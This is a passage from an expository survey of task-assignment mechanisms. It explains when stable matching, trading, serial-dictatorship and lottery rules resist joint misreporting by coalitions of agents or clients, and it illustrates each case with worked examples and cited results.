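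A manager whose priorities contain a cycle might look for another stable mechanism that resists coalitions. If agents may refuse tasks, none exists in the running example. With the true lists, every stable mechanism must choose the only stable assignment, which gives a, b and c to agents 1, 2 and 3. When agent 3 moves c to the top of its list, there are two stable assignments:

- If the mechanism gives b to agent 1 and a to agent 2, agent 3's favour succeeds.
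- If it leaves the assignment unchanged, consider the profile where agent 3's new list is the truth. Agent 1 can then declare every task except b unacceptable. The only stable assignment for those lists gives it b, so it gains by lying alone.

Shirakawa (2022), in *Coordinated Strategic Manipulations and Mechanisms in School Choice*, finds that group strategyproofness conflicts even with a fairly weak notion of stability. He replaces group strategyproofness with a requirement that the mechanism resist certain simple joint lies. The only mechanism that meets this requirement and is weakly stable is one Onur Kesten proposed in 2010. It reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications like agent 3's application for a, so the manager makes the change the coalition would otherwise have made by misreporting. Unlike deferred acceptance, Kesten's mechanism is not strategyproof.

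For managers who insist on full stability, *Coalitional Manipulability in School Choice* (Moreno-García and Torres-Martínez, 2026) compares how vulnerable the stable mechanisms are to joint misreporting. It uses a dozen criteria, such as which coalitions can gain at each profile, how many can, and at how many profiles at least one can. By every criterion, deferred acceptance with agents applying is the least vulnerable or ties for it. The most vulnerable is the reverse version, in which the manager offers each task down its priority order and agents hold the best offer so far.

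Their proof starts from the fact that if a coalition can get certain tasks by misreporting jointly under one stable mechanism, it can get the same tasks under any other, with each member declaring every task unacceptable except the one it wants. The mechanisms therefore differ only in what agents get by reporting truthfully. When agents apply, each gets the best task it has in any stable assignment, which leaves the least to gain from lying, whereas each gets the worst such task when the manager makes the offers.

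Deferred acceptance with agents applying is strategyproof but bossy, and the version with tasks applying is non-bossy but not strategyproof, so each of these two extremes lacks one of the two properties in Pápai's lemma.

The ranking can change if agents must accept whatever they get. In the running example, each task has a different agent at the top of its order, so in the reverse version the manager makes each agent one offer. The assignment is a, b and c whatever the lists contain. This is group strategyproof and stable at every profile, but it ignores the agents' preferences. Moreno-García and Torres-Martínez show that their ranking still holds without a right to refuse if places outnumber agents, but can fail when places are scarce.

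They also examine limits on list length, which are common in school admissions. If every agent in the running example may name only one task, agents 1 and 3 get their first choices and no longer have a reason to misreport together. But agent 2 gets nothing, and could have gotten b by naming it. Limits can thus remove some coalitions' reasons to misreport while giving individuals new ones. Under most of the criteria, one-entry lists and full lists cannot be ranked in general, but one-entry lists do worse when the criterion is whether anyone can gain at a given profile.

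### When those who post the tasks also report

So far, the manager has known the priorities and only agents could lie. Now suppose each task comes from a client who reports a ranking of the agents, and this ranking replaces the task's priority order. Let the clients' true rankings be the orders in the running example, and let agent 3 truly rank c first. If everyone reports honestly, agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets a and agent 3 gets c. Task a's client gets agent 2, its last choice.

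This client can do better by declaring agent 2 unacceptable. Agent 2 then applies for b, whose client prefers agent 2 to agent 1, so agent 1 applies for a instead. Each client gets its favourite agent, while agents 1 and 2 get their second choices.

Even a client with no right to refuse agents can gain by misreporting its ranking if it has two applicants to choose between. Suppose agents 1 and 3 both rank the tasks a, b, c, and agent 2 ranks them b, a, c. The client for a ranks the agents 2, 1, 3, and the client for b ranks them 1, 2, 3. If everyone reports truthfully, agent 1 gets a. If the client for a instead keeps agent 3 over agent 1 in the first round, agent 1 goes to b and displaces agent 2, who then applies for a, giving that client its first choice.

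If the clients made the offers, the agents could gain by misreporting instead, as agent 1 did by refusing every task except b. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides when all rankings are possible.

Mandal shows that when agents apply and every member of a coalition must gain strictly, a successful coalition consists entirely of clients. After its lie, every client in the market does at least as well as before and no agent does better, so no agent would want to take part. The same agents and clients remain unmatched. According to Huang, clients who may leave agents off their lists can together force the stable assignment that is best for them.

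If a coalition can include members who neither gain nor lose, agents can join as well. *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak, 2025) studies agents who misreport to help a client without hurting themselves. Agent 3 can do this in the example if it truly ranks c first. By reporting a, c, b, it still gets c, and the client for a gets agent 1 instead of agent 2. If its true list were a, c, b, it could report c first to help its colleagues, which would leave the clients worse off.

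Such lies are hard to notice. Hosseini and colleagues report that an agent only needs to move one task up its list, and that the resulting assignment is also stable under the true rankings. They also report that when many such pairs act independently, there is always a combination of lists from which no pair can gain by a further change. A fast algorithm finds one whose assignment is stable under the true rankings.

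### Restricting the clients' rankings

A stable mechanism can resist coalitions on both sides if the clients' possible rankings are restricted. Mandal uses a condition called *top dominance*, which José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà introduced in 1994. Roughly, if a client could truthfully rank agents x, y and z in that order, it may never report x, z, y. Similarly, a client that might accept agent 2 after agent 1 cannot report that it would accept only agent 1, which rules out the lie in the first example. If the clients' rankings satisfy top dominance, deferred acceptance with agents applying is weakly group strategyproof for everyone.

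Mandal's general theorem is that any stable mechanism that is strategyproof for both sides is also weakly group strategyproof for both sides, if the reports are varied enough. It is enough, for instance, that every agent can name any one task as its only acceptable one and every client can do the same with agents. The mechanism must then give the same matching as both versions of deferred acceptance, the one in which agents apply and the one in which clients make offers. Agents cannot profitably collude under the first version and clients cannot under the second, so neither side can under the mechanism.

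A natural restriction on rankings may not be enough to make a stable mechanism strategyproof. Suppose everyone orders the other side by a trait such as age and likes people less the further they are from an ideal. In an earlier version of the paper, Mandal shows that no stable mechanism is strategyproof if all such rankings are possible.

These results require each client to take only one agent. Mandal gives an example in which a client with two places and an agent left without a task both gain by colluding. Agents 1 to 5 and clients A, B and C have these rankings, and client A has the two places:

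| Agent or client | True ranking | Honest result | Result of the joint lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | C, A | C | A |
| Agent 2 | A, C | A | C |
| Agent 3 | A | A | nothing |
| Agent 4 | A, B | B | A |
| Agent 5 | B | nothing | B |
| Client A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| Client B | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Client C | 2, 5, 1 | 1 | 2 |

Client A moves agent 4 to the top of its list, and agent 5 pretends to want client C most. Agent 5's application to client C displaces agent 1, who goes to client A. Client A keeps agent 4, which leaves client B free for agent 5. Client A prefers the pair of agents 1 and 4 to the pair 2 and 3, so client A and agent 5 both gain from lying, while agent 3 loses its place.

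Romero-Medina and Triossi (2017), in *Two-sided strategy-proofness in many-to-many matching markets*, find a condition that prevents even this. It forbids any cycle of clients and agents in which each client finds both neighbouring agents acceptable and prefers the next one to the previous one. Two clients who rank the same two acceptable agents in opposite orders form such a cycle with those agents, whereas Ergin's condition allows clients to disagree about the order of agents who are adjacent in their rankings.

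When there is no such circle, the clients effectively share one ranking of the agents. Only one assignment is then stable, and the agents reach it by choosing in the shared order among the clients who would accept them and still have room. The mechanism is strongly group strategyproof for both agents and clients, even when both sides can have several partners. Romero-Medina and Triossi prove that the condition is also necessary. If the clients' rankings contain a circle, then for some agent preferences no stable mechanism is even strategyproof.

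## Several tasks each, staffing constraints and ties

Most managers give each person more than one task and have rules about who can work where. Some employees don't mind which of two tasks they get. Each of these conditions changes which mechanisms resist joint misreporting.

### Several tasks each

Suppose each agent can take up to $k$ tasks and ranks sets of tasks, or *bundles*, without ties. An agent may prefer a small bundle to a large one, since tasks can be a burden. Joseph Root and David Ahn start with two agents in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*.

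If two agents' favourite bundles have no task in common, an efficient mechanism gives each agent its favourite. If the favourites clash, a strategyproof and efficient mechanism gives one agent its favourite and the other its best bundle from the remaining tasks. Root and Ahn call the first agent the *local dictator* for that clash. Which agent is the local dictator can depend only on the two favourites, so such a mechanism amounts to a list of local dictators, one for every possible clash.

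The list must also discourage lies about the favourite. Suppose both agents want both a and b, and agent 1 is the local dictator, so agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 2 would be the local dictator when it wanted only b and agent 1 still wanted both, it could get b by claiming to want only b. To prevent this, any two clashes that differ only in one agent's favourite must have the same local dictator.

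When agents take one task each, this rule has no effect. With tasks a, b and c, the agents clash when both want the same task, so each agent has a different favourite in each of the three possible clashes. The manager can therefore name a local dictator for each clash separately, which amounts to giving each task an owner and yields the eight mechanisms mentioned earlier.

Bundles connect clashes that used to be separate:

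| Agent 1's favourite | Agent 2's favourite |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| a | a and b |
| a and b | a and b |
| a and b | b |
| b | b |

Only one agent's favourite changes from each row to the next. If the local dictator also changed between two rows, one of the agents could exploit the change, so all five clashes must have the same local dictator. This rules out agent 1 owning a while agent 2 owns b. A similar chain connects any two clashes, so the same agent is the local dictator in all of them.

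Root and Ahn extend the result to any number of agents by induction. They show that one particular agent must always get its favourite bundle, which leaves the same problem with one agent fewer. So if agents can hold two or more tasks, only sequential dictatorships, in which agents choose in turn, are both group strategyproof and Pareto efficient. The other trading mechanisms that work for single tasks no longer have both properties.

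Pápai had proved this in 2001 for agents who may take any number of tasks. Hatfield proved a similar theorem in 2009 for agents who must each fill a quota. Root and Ahn describe that quota as a minimum, while Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, describe it as an exact number that is the same for everyone. Hosseini and Larson also report that Ehlers and Klaus reached essentially the same conclusion for a narrower class of preferences, in which replacing a task with a better one always improves a bundle. The trading mechanisms are therefore still ruled out under these simpler preferences.

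Choosing in turn is harder on later agents when each agent can take several tasks, because the first may take most of the good ones. A manager could compensate the agents who choose late by letting them take more tasks. Suppose agent 1 chooses one task and agent 2 gets the other two. If agent 1 takes a, agent 2 gets b and c. But agent 1 may prefer b and c together to a, while agent 2 prefers a to both, so they would like to swap. According to Hosseini and Larson, Pápai found in work on quotas that if agents merely prefer more tasks to fewer, every agent after the first may choose at most one.

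Hosseini and Larson avoid this problem by assuming *lexicographic* preferences. Such an agent compares two bundles by the best task that is in only one of them, so agent 1 would never give up task *a* for any number of lesser tasks. The manager can then set any quotas, for example by seniority. Hosseini and Larson consider mechanisms for which no other assignment of the same number of tasks would be better for some agents and worse for none. They prove that the only such mechanisms that are strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral are serial dictatorships with quotas. Without neutrality, the order in which agents choose may depend on what earlier agents took.

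Lexicographic preferences seem plausible when one task matters far more than the others, but not when bundles differ mainly in the number of hours.

Many managers would rather let agents pick one task at a time, as sports teams do when they draft players. Suppose agent 1 picks first and third, agent 2 picks second, agent 1 ranks the tasks a, b, c, and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a. If agent 1 picks honestly, it gets a and c. If it takes b first, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 gets a and b, which it prefers. Hosseini and Larson prove that whenever some agent picks both before and after another, the mechanism must violate strategyproofness, non-bossiness or their version of efficiency. To satisfy all three, each agent has to take its whole bundle in one turn.

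### Who may work where, and with whom

A manager may need at least two people on the night shift, or may have two employees who cannot work together. Agents can choose in turn under any such constraint, each picking from the options that still leave a feasible assignment for the others. Root and Ahn note that every such sequential dictatorship is group strategyproof and efficient. Suppose four agents must each do a or b, and b needs at least two people. If everyone prefers a, the first two agents take it and the last two must do b.

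Under some constraints, a mechanism works only if one agent always decides. Suppose two agents must join the same one of three projects. They clash whenever their favourites differ, and a chain of clashes connects any two of these cases, so the same agent decides in all of them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, is the same result for any number of agents.

With only two projects, a and b, two clashes are possible, and neither agent has the same favourite in both. If agent 1 decides when it wants a and agent 2 wants b, and agent 2 decides in the opposite case, then the agents do b only if both want it.

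Working in pairs is just as restrictive. If every agent needs exactly one partner and ranks the others, Root and Ahn prove that only sequential dictatorships are group strategyproof and efficient. These mechanisms therefore cannot guarantee that two agents who rank each other first will always work together. For example, suppose there are four agents, and agents 2 and 3 rank each other first. If agent 1 chooses first and picks agent 2, agent 3 has to work with agent 4.

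Minimum staffing allows more mechanisms when agents rank bundles, any number of them may share a task, and the only constraint is that every task needs at least one agent. If the agents' favourite bundles leave some tasks uncovered, any single agent could cover them. Root and Ahn show that every group strategyproof and efficient mechanism in this setting gives all agents their favourite bundles if those cover every task. Otherwise, the mechanism has one agent compromise by taking its best bundle that includes the missing tasks, while the others keep their favourites.

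Which agent has to compromise may depend on what the other agents want, but that agent must not be able to escape by asking for a different bundle that also leaves a gap. For example, suppose all three agents want only the early shift, and agent 3 has to cover the late one. If agent 3 could pass the late shift to agent 2 by claiming to want no shift, it would get a free day by lying.

If each agent can do only one task, a single agent can't fill two gaps, so this result no longer applies. The manager can still use a sequential dictatorship.

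### Choosing who has to compromise

Root and Ahn (2023), in *Local Priority Mechanisms*, describe a way to build mechanisms under any constraint. For every infeasible combination of tasks, the manager names in advance one or more agents who must compromise. The procedure starts with everyone's first choice. If that combination is infeasible, the agents named for it move to their next choices, and this repeats until the combination is feasible.

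Serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance all fit this recipe. In deferred acceptance, for example, the applicants the manager rejects are the ones who compromise. The rule that fills first choices before second choices does not fit it.

A careless choice of compromisers invites collusion. In one of Root and Ahn's examples, three agents may share tasks unless agent 3 does a. In that case, agent 2 cannot do a, and agent 1 can do it only if agent 2 does c. The manager names these compromisers:

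| Infeasible combination (agents 1, 2, 3) | Who must compromise |
|---|---|
| a, a, a | 1 and 2 |
| a, b, a | 1 |
| b, a, a | 2 |
| c, a, a | 2 |

Agent 1 ranks the tasks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks a first. If everyone reports truthfully, all three ask for a, and agents 1 and 2 must both compromise, with agent 1 getting b and agent 2 getting c. If agent 2 instead asks for c from the start, the combination a, c, a is feasible. Agent 2 still gets c, but agent 1 now gets a, so the two can collude.

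The mistake is that agent 1 has to compromise although agent 2's move alone would solve the problem. Root and Ahn rule this out with *forward consistency*. If only some of the named agents move, the others must still compromise at the new combination. This mechanism violates the condition because nobody has to compromise after agent 2 moves to c. The manager can repair the mechanism by naming only agent 2 for a, a, a. Agent 2 then moves to c, agent 1 keeps a, and agent 2's misreport no longer changes anything.

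In another example, all three agents rank a first and b second. Agent 1 compromises first, which leads to a second infeasible combination where agent 2 must compromise too. Both get b, and agent 3 gets a. If agent 2 asks for b from the start, agent 3 must compromise instead of agent 1 under the manager's list. Agent 2 still gets b, but agent 1 gets a. *Backward consistency* rules this out by requiring, roughly, that an agent who will eventually have to compromise cannot change who else compromises by doing so early.

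Root and Ahn prove that a mechanism is group strategyproof if its compromisers satisfy both conditions and its procedure always reaches a feasible assignment. Such a mechanism is also Pareto efficient. Deferred acceptance satisfies forward consistency, so when it is not group strategyproof, it must violate backward consistency. Agent 3's favour in the running example is such a violation, because agent 3 gives up a in advance.

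### When agents are indifferent

Choosing in turn needs a small change if agents may be indifferent between tasks. The first agent keeps only the assignments that give it one of its favourite tasks, and each later agent does the same with the assignments that remain. This mechanism is Pareto efficient. It is also weakly group strategyproof, because the earliest member of a coalition still cannot strictly gain.

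But when agents can have ties in their preferences, an agent can misreport to help another without becoming worse off. Suppose three agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3, and everyone dislikes task c. Agent 1 likes a and b equally, agent 2 likes only a, and agent 3 likes only b. If all report honestly, agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets a and agent 3 gets c. If agent 1 claims to like only a, it gets a, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets b. Agent 1 is no worse off, and agent 3 gains.

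Ehlers proved in 2002 that no efficient mechanism can avoid this problem. The same three agents and tasks are enough to show why. Suppose a mechanism is efficient and group strategyproof, and consider profiles in which two agents like only a and the third likes only b, or the reverse. The third agent must get the task it likes, and the mechanism chooses which of the other two gets the task they both like.

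No agent can win a against one colleague and b against the other. Suppose agent 1 does, winning a against agent 2 and b against agent 3. Suppose also that agent 1 likes both tasks, agent 2 likes only a, and agent 3 likes only b. Agent 1 must get a or b, since it could get either by claiming to like only that one. One of its colleagues then gets c. Agent 1 can help that colleague by claiming to like only the other task. It wins that task, and the colleague gets the task agent 1 would otherwise have had.

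Next, suppose all three agents like both a and b. One of them must get c. Say agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c. If agent 1 claims to like only a and agent 2 claims to like only b, they must keep these tasks, and agent 3 must still get c, or agent 3 would have a reason to collude with them. Agent 3 also cannot get a or b by claiming to like only that task. Agent 1 therefore wins a against agent 3, and agent 2 wins b against agent 3.

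Applying the first step repeatedly gives a contradiction. Agent 1 wins a against agent 3, so it loses b to agent 2. Then agent 2 loses a to agent 3, so agent 3 loses b to agent 1, so agent 1 loses a to agent 2, so agent 2 loses b to agent 3. But agent 2 wins b against agent 3.

A manager who has to allow ties must therefore give up either efficiency or strong group strategyproofness. Weak group strategyproofness is easier to keep, even when teams also rank the agents and both sides may have ties. *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* describes an algorithm for this case that is weakly group strategyproof for the agents. Each agent is at first eligible only for its favourite teams. The algorithm fills the teams' places as well as it can from the eligible agents, and any agent without a place becomes eligible for its next favourites.

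The result is also Pareto efficient when the teams' preferences count as well as the agents', so a change that helps some agents but leaves a team with people it ranks lower is not a Pareto improvement.

### Agents who only say which tasks they can do

Some managers ask each agent only which tasks it can do or would accept, instead of asking for a ranking. The agent is then indifferent between all the tasks it names. The argument above used only such yes-or-no reports, so no efficient mechanism without lotteries can be group strategyproof if each agent gets at most one task. According to Ortega's *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences* (2017), Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved this in 2004.

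*Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (Aziz, Islam and Pápai, 2025) presents the *SAFE* mechanisms, which assign as many agents as possible to tasks they accept. They never leave an agent without a task while a lower-priority agent does a task the first would accept. The mechanisms fill tasks one at a time, giving each to the highest-priority remaining agent who accepts it. To avoid wasting agents, they start with sets of tasks that have exactly as many willing agents as tasks. If there is no such set, they follow a fixed order of tasks.

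The SAFE mechanisms are strategyproof. Aziz and colleagues also call them non-bossy, but they mean only that an agent who gets no task either way cannot change anyone else's result. An agent who gets a task can still change who else gets one. Suppose agent 1 accepts a and b, agent 2 accepts only a, and agent 3 accepts only b. Agent 1 has the highest priority for both tasks, and a comes first in the fixed order. Agent 1 gets a, and agent 3 gets b. If agent 1 claims to accept only b, then a has exactly one willing agent, so agent 2 gets it. Agent 1 gets b, which it also accepts, and agent 3 gets nothing. Agent 1's misreport therefore helps agent 2 without hurting agent 1, which violates strong group strategyproofness. Every efficient mechanism without lotteries violates it too.

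Allowing several tasks per agent can remove this problem, although it made matters worse for agents with strict rankings of bundles. Suppose each agent wants as many acceptable tasks as possible, and the agents choose in turn. The first agent takes every acceptable task, so it can help others only by giving up a task it wants. Ortega points out that such mechanisms are group strategyproof if agents can hide acceptable tasks but can't claim unacceptable ones. This assumption is reasonable if a manager can punish an agent who accepts a task and then doesn't do it.

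Giving the first agent everything it will accept is hardly fair, so Ortega compares two ways of sharing. In both, an agent's share of a task is its chance of getting one of that task's places. The *egalitarian* rule fills every place and makes the smallest expected number of tasks per agent as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In the *competitive equilibrium* rule, every agent gets the same amount of pretend money, and the manager sets prices at which the agents' purchases exactly fill the places.

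Ortega proves that the egalitarian rule is group strategyproof in the strong sense and that the competitive equilibrium is not. In his example, seven agents share four tasks, a to d, with four places each:

| Agents | Tasks they accept | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |
| 4 | a, c, d | the truth |
| 5 | a, b, d | the truth |
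| 6 | a, b, c | the truth |
| 7 | a | the truth |

If everyone is honest, both rules give agents 1 to 6 an expected 2.5 tasks each and agent 7 one task. In the competitive equilibrium, each agent has 1 unit of money and a place costs 0.4. Agent 7 buys one place in a, and each of the others spends all their money on 2.5 places.

Agents 1, 2 and 3 then each hide a different task. Exactly four agents now report each of b, c and d, so there is no competition for these tasks and their price can fall to zero. Agents 1 to 6 each get two of them and can spend all their money on a. The seven agents then share the four places in a equally, which gives agents 1 to 6 about 2.57 tasks each and agent 7 about 0.57. Other equilibrium prices are possible after the lie, but none leaves the coalition with less than 2.5.

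The same lie gains nothing under the egalitarian rule, which does not use prices. Agents 1 to 6 each get two of the uncontested tasks, as before. Agent 7 has the fewest tasks, so the rule gives it a full place in a. The other six agents share the remaining three places, for a total of 2.5 tasks each.

A small change to the egalitarian rule would make it vulnerable to joint misreporting. Agents who want a task with enough places for everyone might argue that getting it should not reduce their share of the contested tasks. Ortega therefore considers a version that first hands out the uncontested tasks and then divides the rest as equally as possible, ignoring what each agent already has. In the example, this version gives each coalition member 2.57 tasks after the lie.

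Splitting each task equally among everyone who accepts it would satisfy that argument and resist joint misreporting, but it would give agents 1 to 3 an expected 2.97 tasks each and agent 7 only 0.57.

### Tasks with publicly known values

Sometimes everyone agrees on how valuable the tasks are, but only the agents know which ones they can do. Auricchio and Zhang's *On the Manipulability of Maximum Vertex-Weighted Bipartite b-Matching Mechanisms* gives the example of a company that makes one employee responsible for each project. Employees want prestigious projects, up to a workload limit, and the company wants to maximise the total value of the projects it assigns.

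A mechanism that always maximises this value gives agents a reason to lie. Suppose agent 1 can do project A, worth 1, or project B, worth 0.1, and agent 2 can do A or project C, also worth 0.1. Each agent can take only one project. The best total is 1.1, with one agent doing A and the other doing a small project. The agent assigned the small project can hide it, and the manager must then give that agent A to maximise the total.

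Auricchio and Zhang instead recommend a greedy rule. The manager assigns tasks from the most to the least valuable, giving each to the first agent in a fixed order who can do it and still has room. They show that each agent gets the most valuable tasks it can do among those the earlier agents have left. The rule is therefore the same as letting the agents choose in turn, and if all the values differ, it is group strategyproof in the strong sense.

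It can miss up to half of the possible value. Suppose agent 1 can do two tasks of almost equal value, and agent 2 can do only the slightly better one. If agent 1 takes that task, the other stays undone. Auricchio and Zhang prove that no strategyproof mechanism without lotteries can guarantee more than half of the possible value.

If two tasks have the same value, agents can again benefit from colluding. Suppose agent 1 can do both a and b, agent 2 can do only b, and agent 3 can do only a. The rule gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2. If agent 1 hides that it can do a, it gets b, which is worth the same to it, and agent 3 gets a. A manager could prevent this by giving every task a different value, for instance by adding a small bonus to one of two tied tasks.

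### Identical copies

In the last example, the two tasks had equal value, but agents 2 and 3 could each do only one of them. Ties are much less harmful when the tasks are interchangeable, such as two identical shifts.

To see the difference, suppose that agents who already own tasks trade in cycles, and that a fixed order decides which task an indifferent agent points to. Agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c. Agent 1 likes b and c equally and prefers both to a, agent 2 likes a and b equally and prefers both to c, and agent 3 ranks the tasks a, c, b. If the tie-breaking order makes agents 1 and 2 point to each other's tasks, they swap, and agent 3 keeps c. If agent 2 had kept b and agents 1 and 3 had swapped, agent 3 would have been better off and nobody worse off. Agent 2 can bring this about by claiming to like b best.

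The *strong core* can be empty, which means that whatever the assignment, some group can trade among themselves so that one member gains and none loses. Suppose agent 2 now prefers a to b, like agent 3. Whichever of the two swaps with agent 1, the other can offer agent 1 an equally good trade.

*The Strong Core of Housing Markets with Partial Order Preferences* (Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds a strong-core assignment whenever one exists, even if agents cannot compare some of the tasks, and proves that the algorithm is group strategyproof. This is consistent with Ehlers's theorem because the algorithm does not have to produce an assignment when the strong core is empty.

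Sandholtz and Tai showed in 2026 that top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking is efficient and group strategyproof if every agent is indifferent between copies of the same type of task and ranks the types strictly. In a precise sense, they also showed, these are the most general ties for which the mechanism keeps both properties. In the example above, agent 1 treated b and c as equivalent and agent 2 treated a and b as equivalent, so no single division of the tasks into types fits both agents.

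When tasks have identical copies, Pápai's lemma needs a different version of non-bossiness. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, proves that a mechanism is group strategyproof if and only if it is strategyproof and *welfare non-bossy*, meaning that an agent who is equally well off after changing its report cannot make anyone else better or worse off. Ordinary non-bossiness forbids harmless changes, such as one that only affects which of two identical shifts a colleague gets. It also allows harmful ones, in which an agent switches from one copy to another and changes a colleague's type of task.

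Klaus also finds that Ma's theorem does not extend to identical copies. For three agents who own tasks of one type and two who own tasks of another, she constructs a mechanism that is individually rational, efficient and group strategyproof, but sometimes gives an agent a different type of task than top trading cycles would under any fixed tie-breaking. A computer search showed that, with two types, no such example exists for fewer than five agents.

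The short proof of Ma's theorem fails when tasks have identical copies. It relies on lists that rank a particular task first and the agent's own task second, and an agent cannot submit such a list if either task has a copy, since the copy must have the same rank. Because agents have fewer possible lies, the mechanism has to meet fewer conditions, so a manager whose tasks include copies has more group strategyproof mechanisms to choose from.

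## Lotteries and even sharing of work

Without lotteries, a mechanism has to favour one of two agents with identical lists. *Random assignment with multi-unit demands* (Aziz 2014) gives this as the reason for drawing lots, since both agents have an equal right to each task. But agents who could not gain from a joint lie under any single outcome of the draw may still gain by exchanging chances before it takes place.

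### Comparing lotteries

Agents report rankings, not how much more they like one task than another. One lottery is therefore clearly better than another only if it is better for every strength of preference that fits the agent's ranking. The usual test is *first-order stochastic dominance*. Let $p(y)$ be the chance of getting task $y$ under lottery $p$. Then $p$ dominates $q$ for agent $i$ if, for every task $x$,

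$$\sum_{y \, R_i \, x} p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \, R_i \, x} q(y),$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one $x$. In words, the chance of getting $x$ or something better is never lower under $p$ and is sometimes higher.

Here are three lotteries for an agent who ranks the tasks a, b, c:

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
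| $q$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $r$ | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Lottery $p$ dominates both $q$ and $r$. Neither $q$ nor $r$ dominates the other, because $q$ gives a better chance of a and $r$ gives a better chance of avoiding c. An agent who values the tasks at 10, 9 and 0 expects 6.5 from $q$ and 7.5 from $r$. An agent with the same ranking but values of 10, 1 and 0 expects about 5.2 from $q$ and 0.8 from $r$.

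A mechanism that uses lotteries is strategyproof if the lottery an agent gets by reporting truthfully always dominates or equals any lottery it could get by lying. Whether such a mechanism is also group strategyproof depends heavily on how the definition treats two lotteries when neither dominates the other.

### Drawing an order and eating shares

In *random serial dictatorship*, the manager draws one of the $n!$ orders of the agents with equal probability, and the agents choose in turn. Honest reporting is best under every order, so it is also best before the draw. Agents with identical lists face identical lotteries, and every assignment the draw can produce is Pareto efficient, a property called *ex post efficiency*.

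Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, recalls a theorem by Sophie Bade for the case where there is one of each task. If a manager takes any strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient mechanism and assigns the agents' roles in it at random, the result is random serial dictatorship. Giving out ownership rights at random and letting the agents trade in cycles is therefore equivalent to random serial dictatorship.

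*On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment* (2025) settles a long-standing question by showing that random serial dictatorship is not the only strategyproof mechanism that treats equals equally and always ends in an efficient assignment. But no strategyproof mechanism that meets a further regularity condition gives some agents better lotteries than random serial dictatorship without giving others worse ones.

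The main alternative is the *probabilistic serial* rule, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced in 2001. It treats each task as a cake. All agents eat at the same speed, each from its favourite cake that still has some left, and the share of a cake an agent eats is its chance of getting that task. The manager can then always draw an assignment in a way that matches these chances.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the tasks a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. If a full cake takes one agent one hour, the rule works as follows:

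1. For half an hour, agents 1 and 2 eat a while agent 3 eats b. This finishes a and leaves half of b.
2. All three then eat b, which lasts ten minutes and gives each of them another sixth.
3. They share c equally for the last twenty minutes.

Agents 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 chance of a, 1/6 of b and 1/3 of c. Agent 3 has a 2/3 chance of b and 1/3 of c. Random serial dictatorship gives the same chances here, but the two mechanisms often differ.

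If two agents rank the tasks a, b, c, d and two rank them b, a, c, d, random serial dictatorship gives each agent a 5/12 chance of its first choice and a 1/12 chance of its second. Everyone would gain if the two pairs swapped their chances of a second choice, and the probabilistic serial rule achieves this by giving each agent a 1/2 chance of its first choice. The rule always produces lotteries that such swaps cannot improve, a property known as *SD-efficiency*. It also never leaves an agent preferring a colleague's lottery, whereas random serial dictatorship can (*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, 2026).

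However, one agent can sometimes gain by lying. In the three-agent example, suppose agent 1 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. If it lies and eats b first, it gets a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of a, which raises its expected value from 6.5 to 7. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that an agent lying alone can never get a lottery that dominates its truthful one, so whether such a lie helps depends on the agent's values.

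### How a coalition gains from the draw

Now let agents 1 and 2 both report b, a, c. The table shows what happens under each order of random serial dictatorship, with the tasks of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that sequence:

| Order | All honest | Agents 1 and 2 lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a, c, b | b, a, c |
| 2, 1, 3 | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c, a, b | a, b, c |
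| 3, 1, 2 | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c, a, b | c, a, b |

Each liar still has a 1/2 chance of a, but its chance of b rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and its chance of c falls from 1/3 to 1/6. These are lotteries $q$ and $p$ from the earlier table, so both liars gain, however strongly they prefer a to b. Zhang (2017), in *Essays on Matching Theory*, uses this example and notes that the same lie produces the same improvement under the probabilistic serial rule.

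Under every order in which the lie changes the outcome, the liar who chooses earlier does worse than it would by being honest, so this collusion fails under any fixed order. Before the draw, however, neither agent knows who will choose earlier. Under the order 1, 3, 2, agent 1 takes b, its second choice, instead of a, its first. This keeps b away from agent 3 and lifts agent 2 from its last choice to its first. Agent 2 does the same for agent 1 under the order 2, 3, 1. Agent 3 loses in both cases, and its chance of b drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

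Random serial dictatorship thus fails even the weak version of group strategyproofness, although it is strategyproof and non-bossy. Bade (2016), in *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems*, proves that it is non-bossy. Suppose an agent misreports its list and its lottery stays the same. Under each order, the lie gives it the same task or a worse one. A worse task under any order would worsen its overall chances, so it must get the same task under every order. Serial dictatorship with a fixed order is non-bossy, so nobody else's task changes either.

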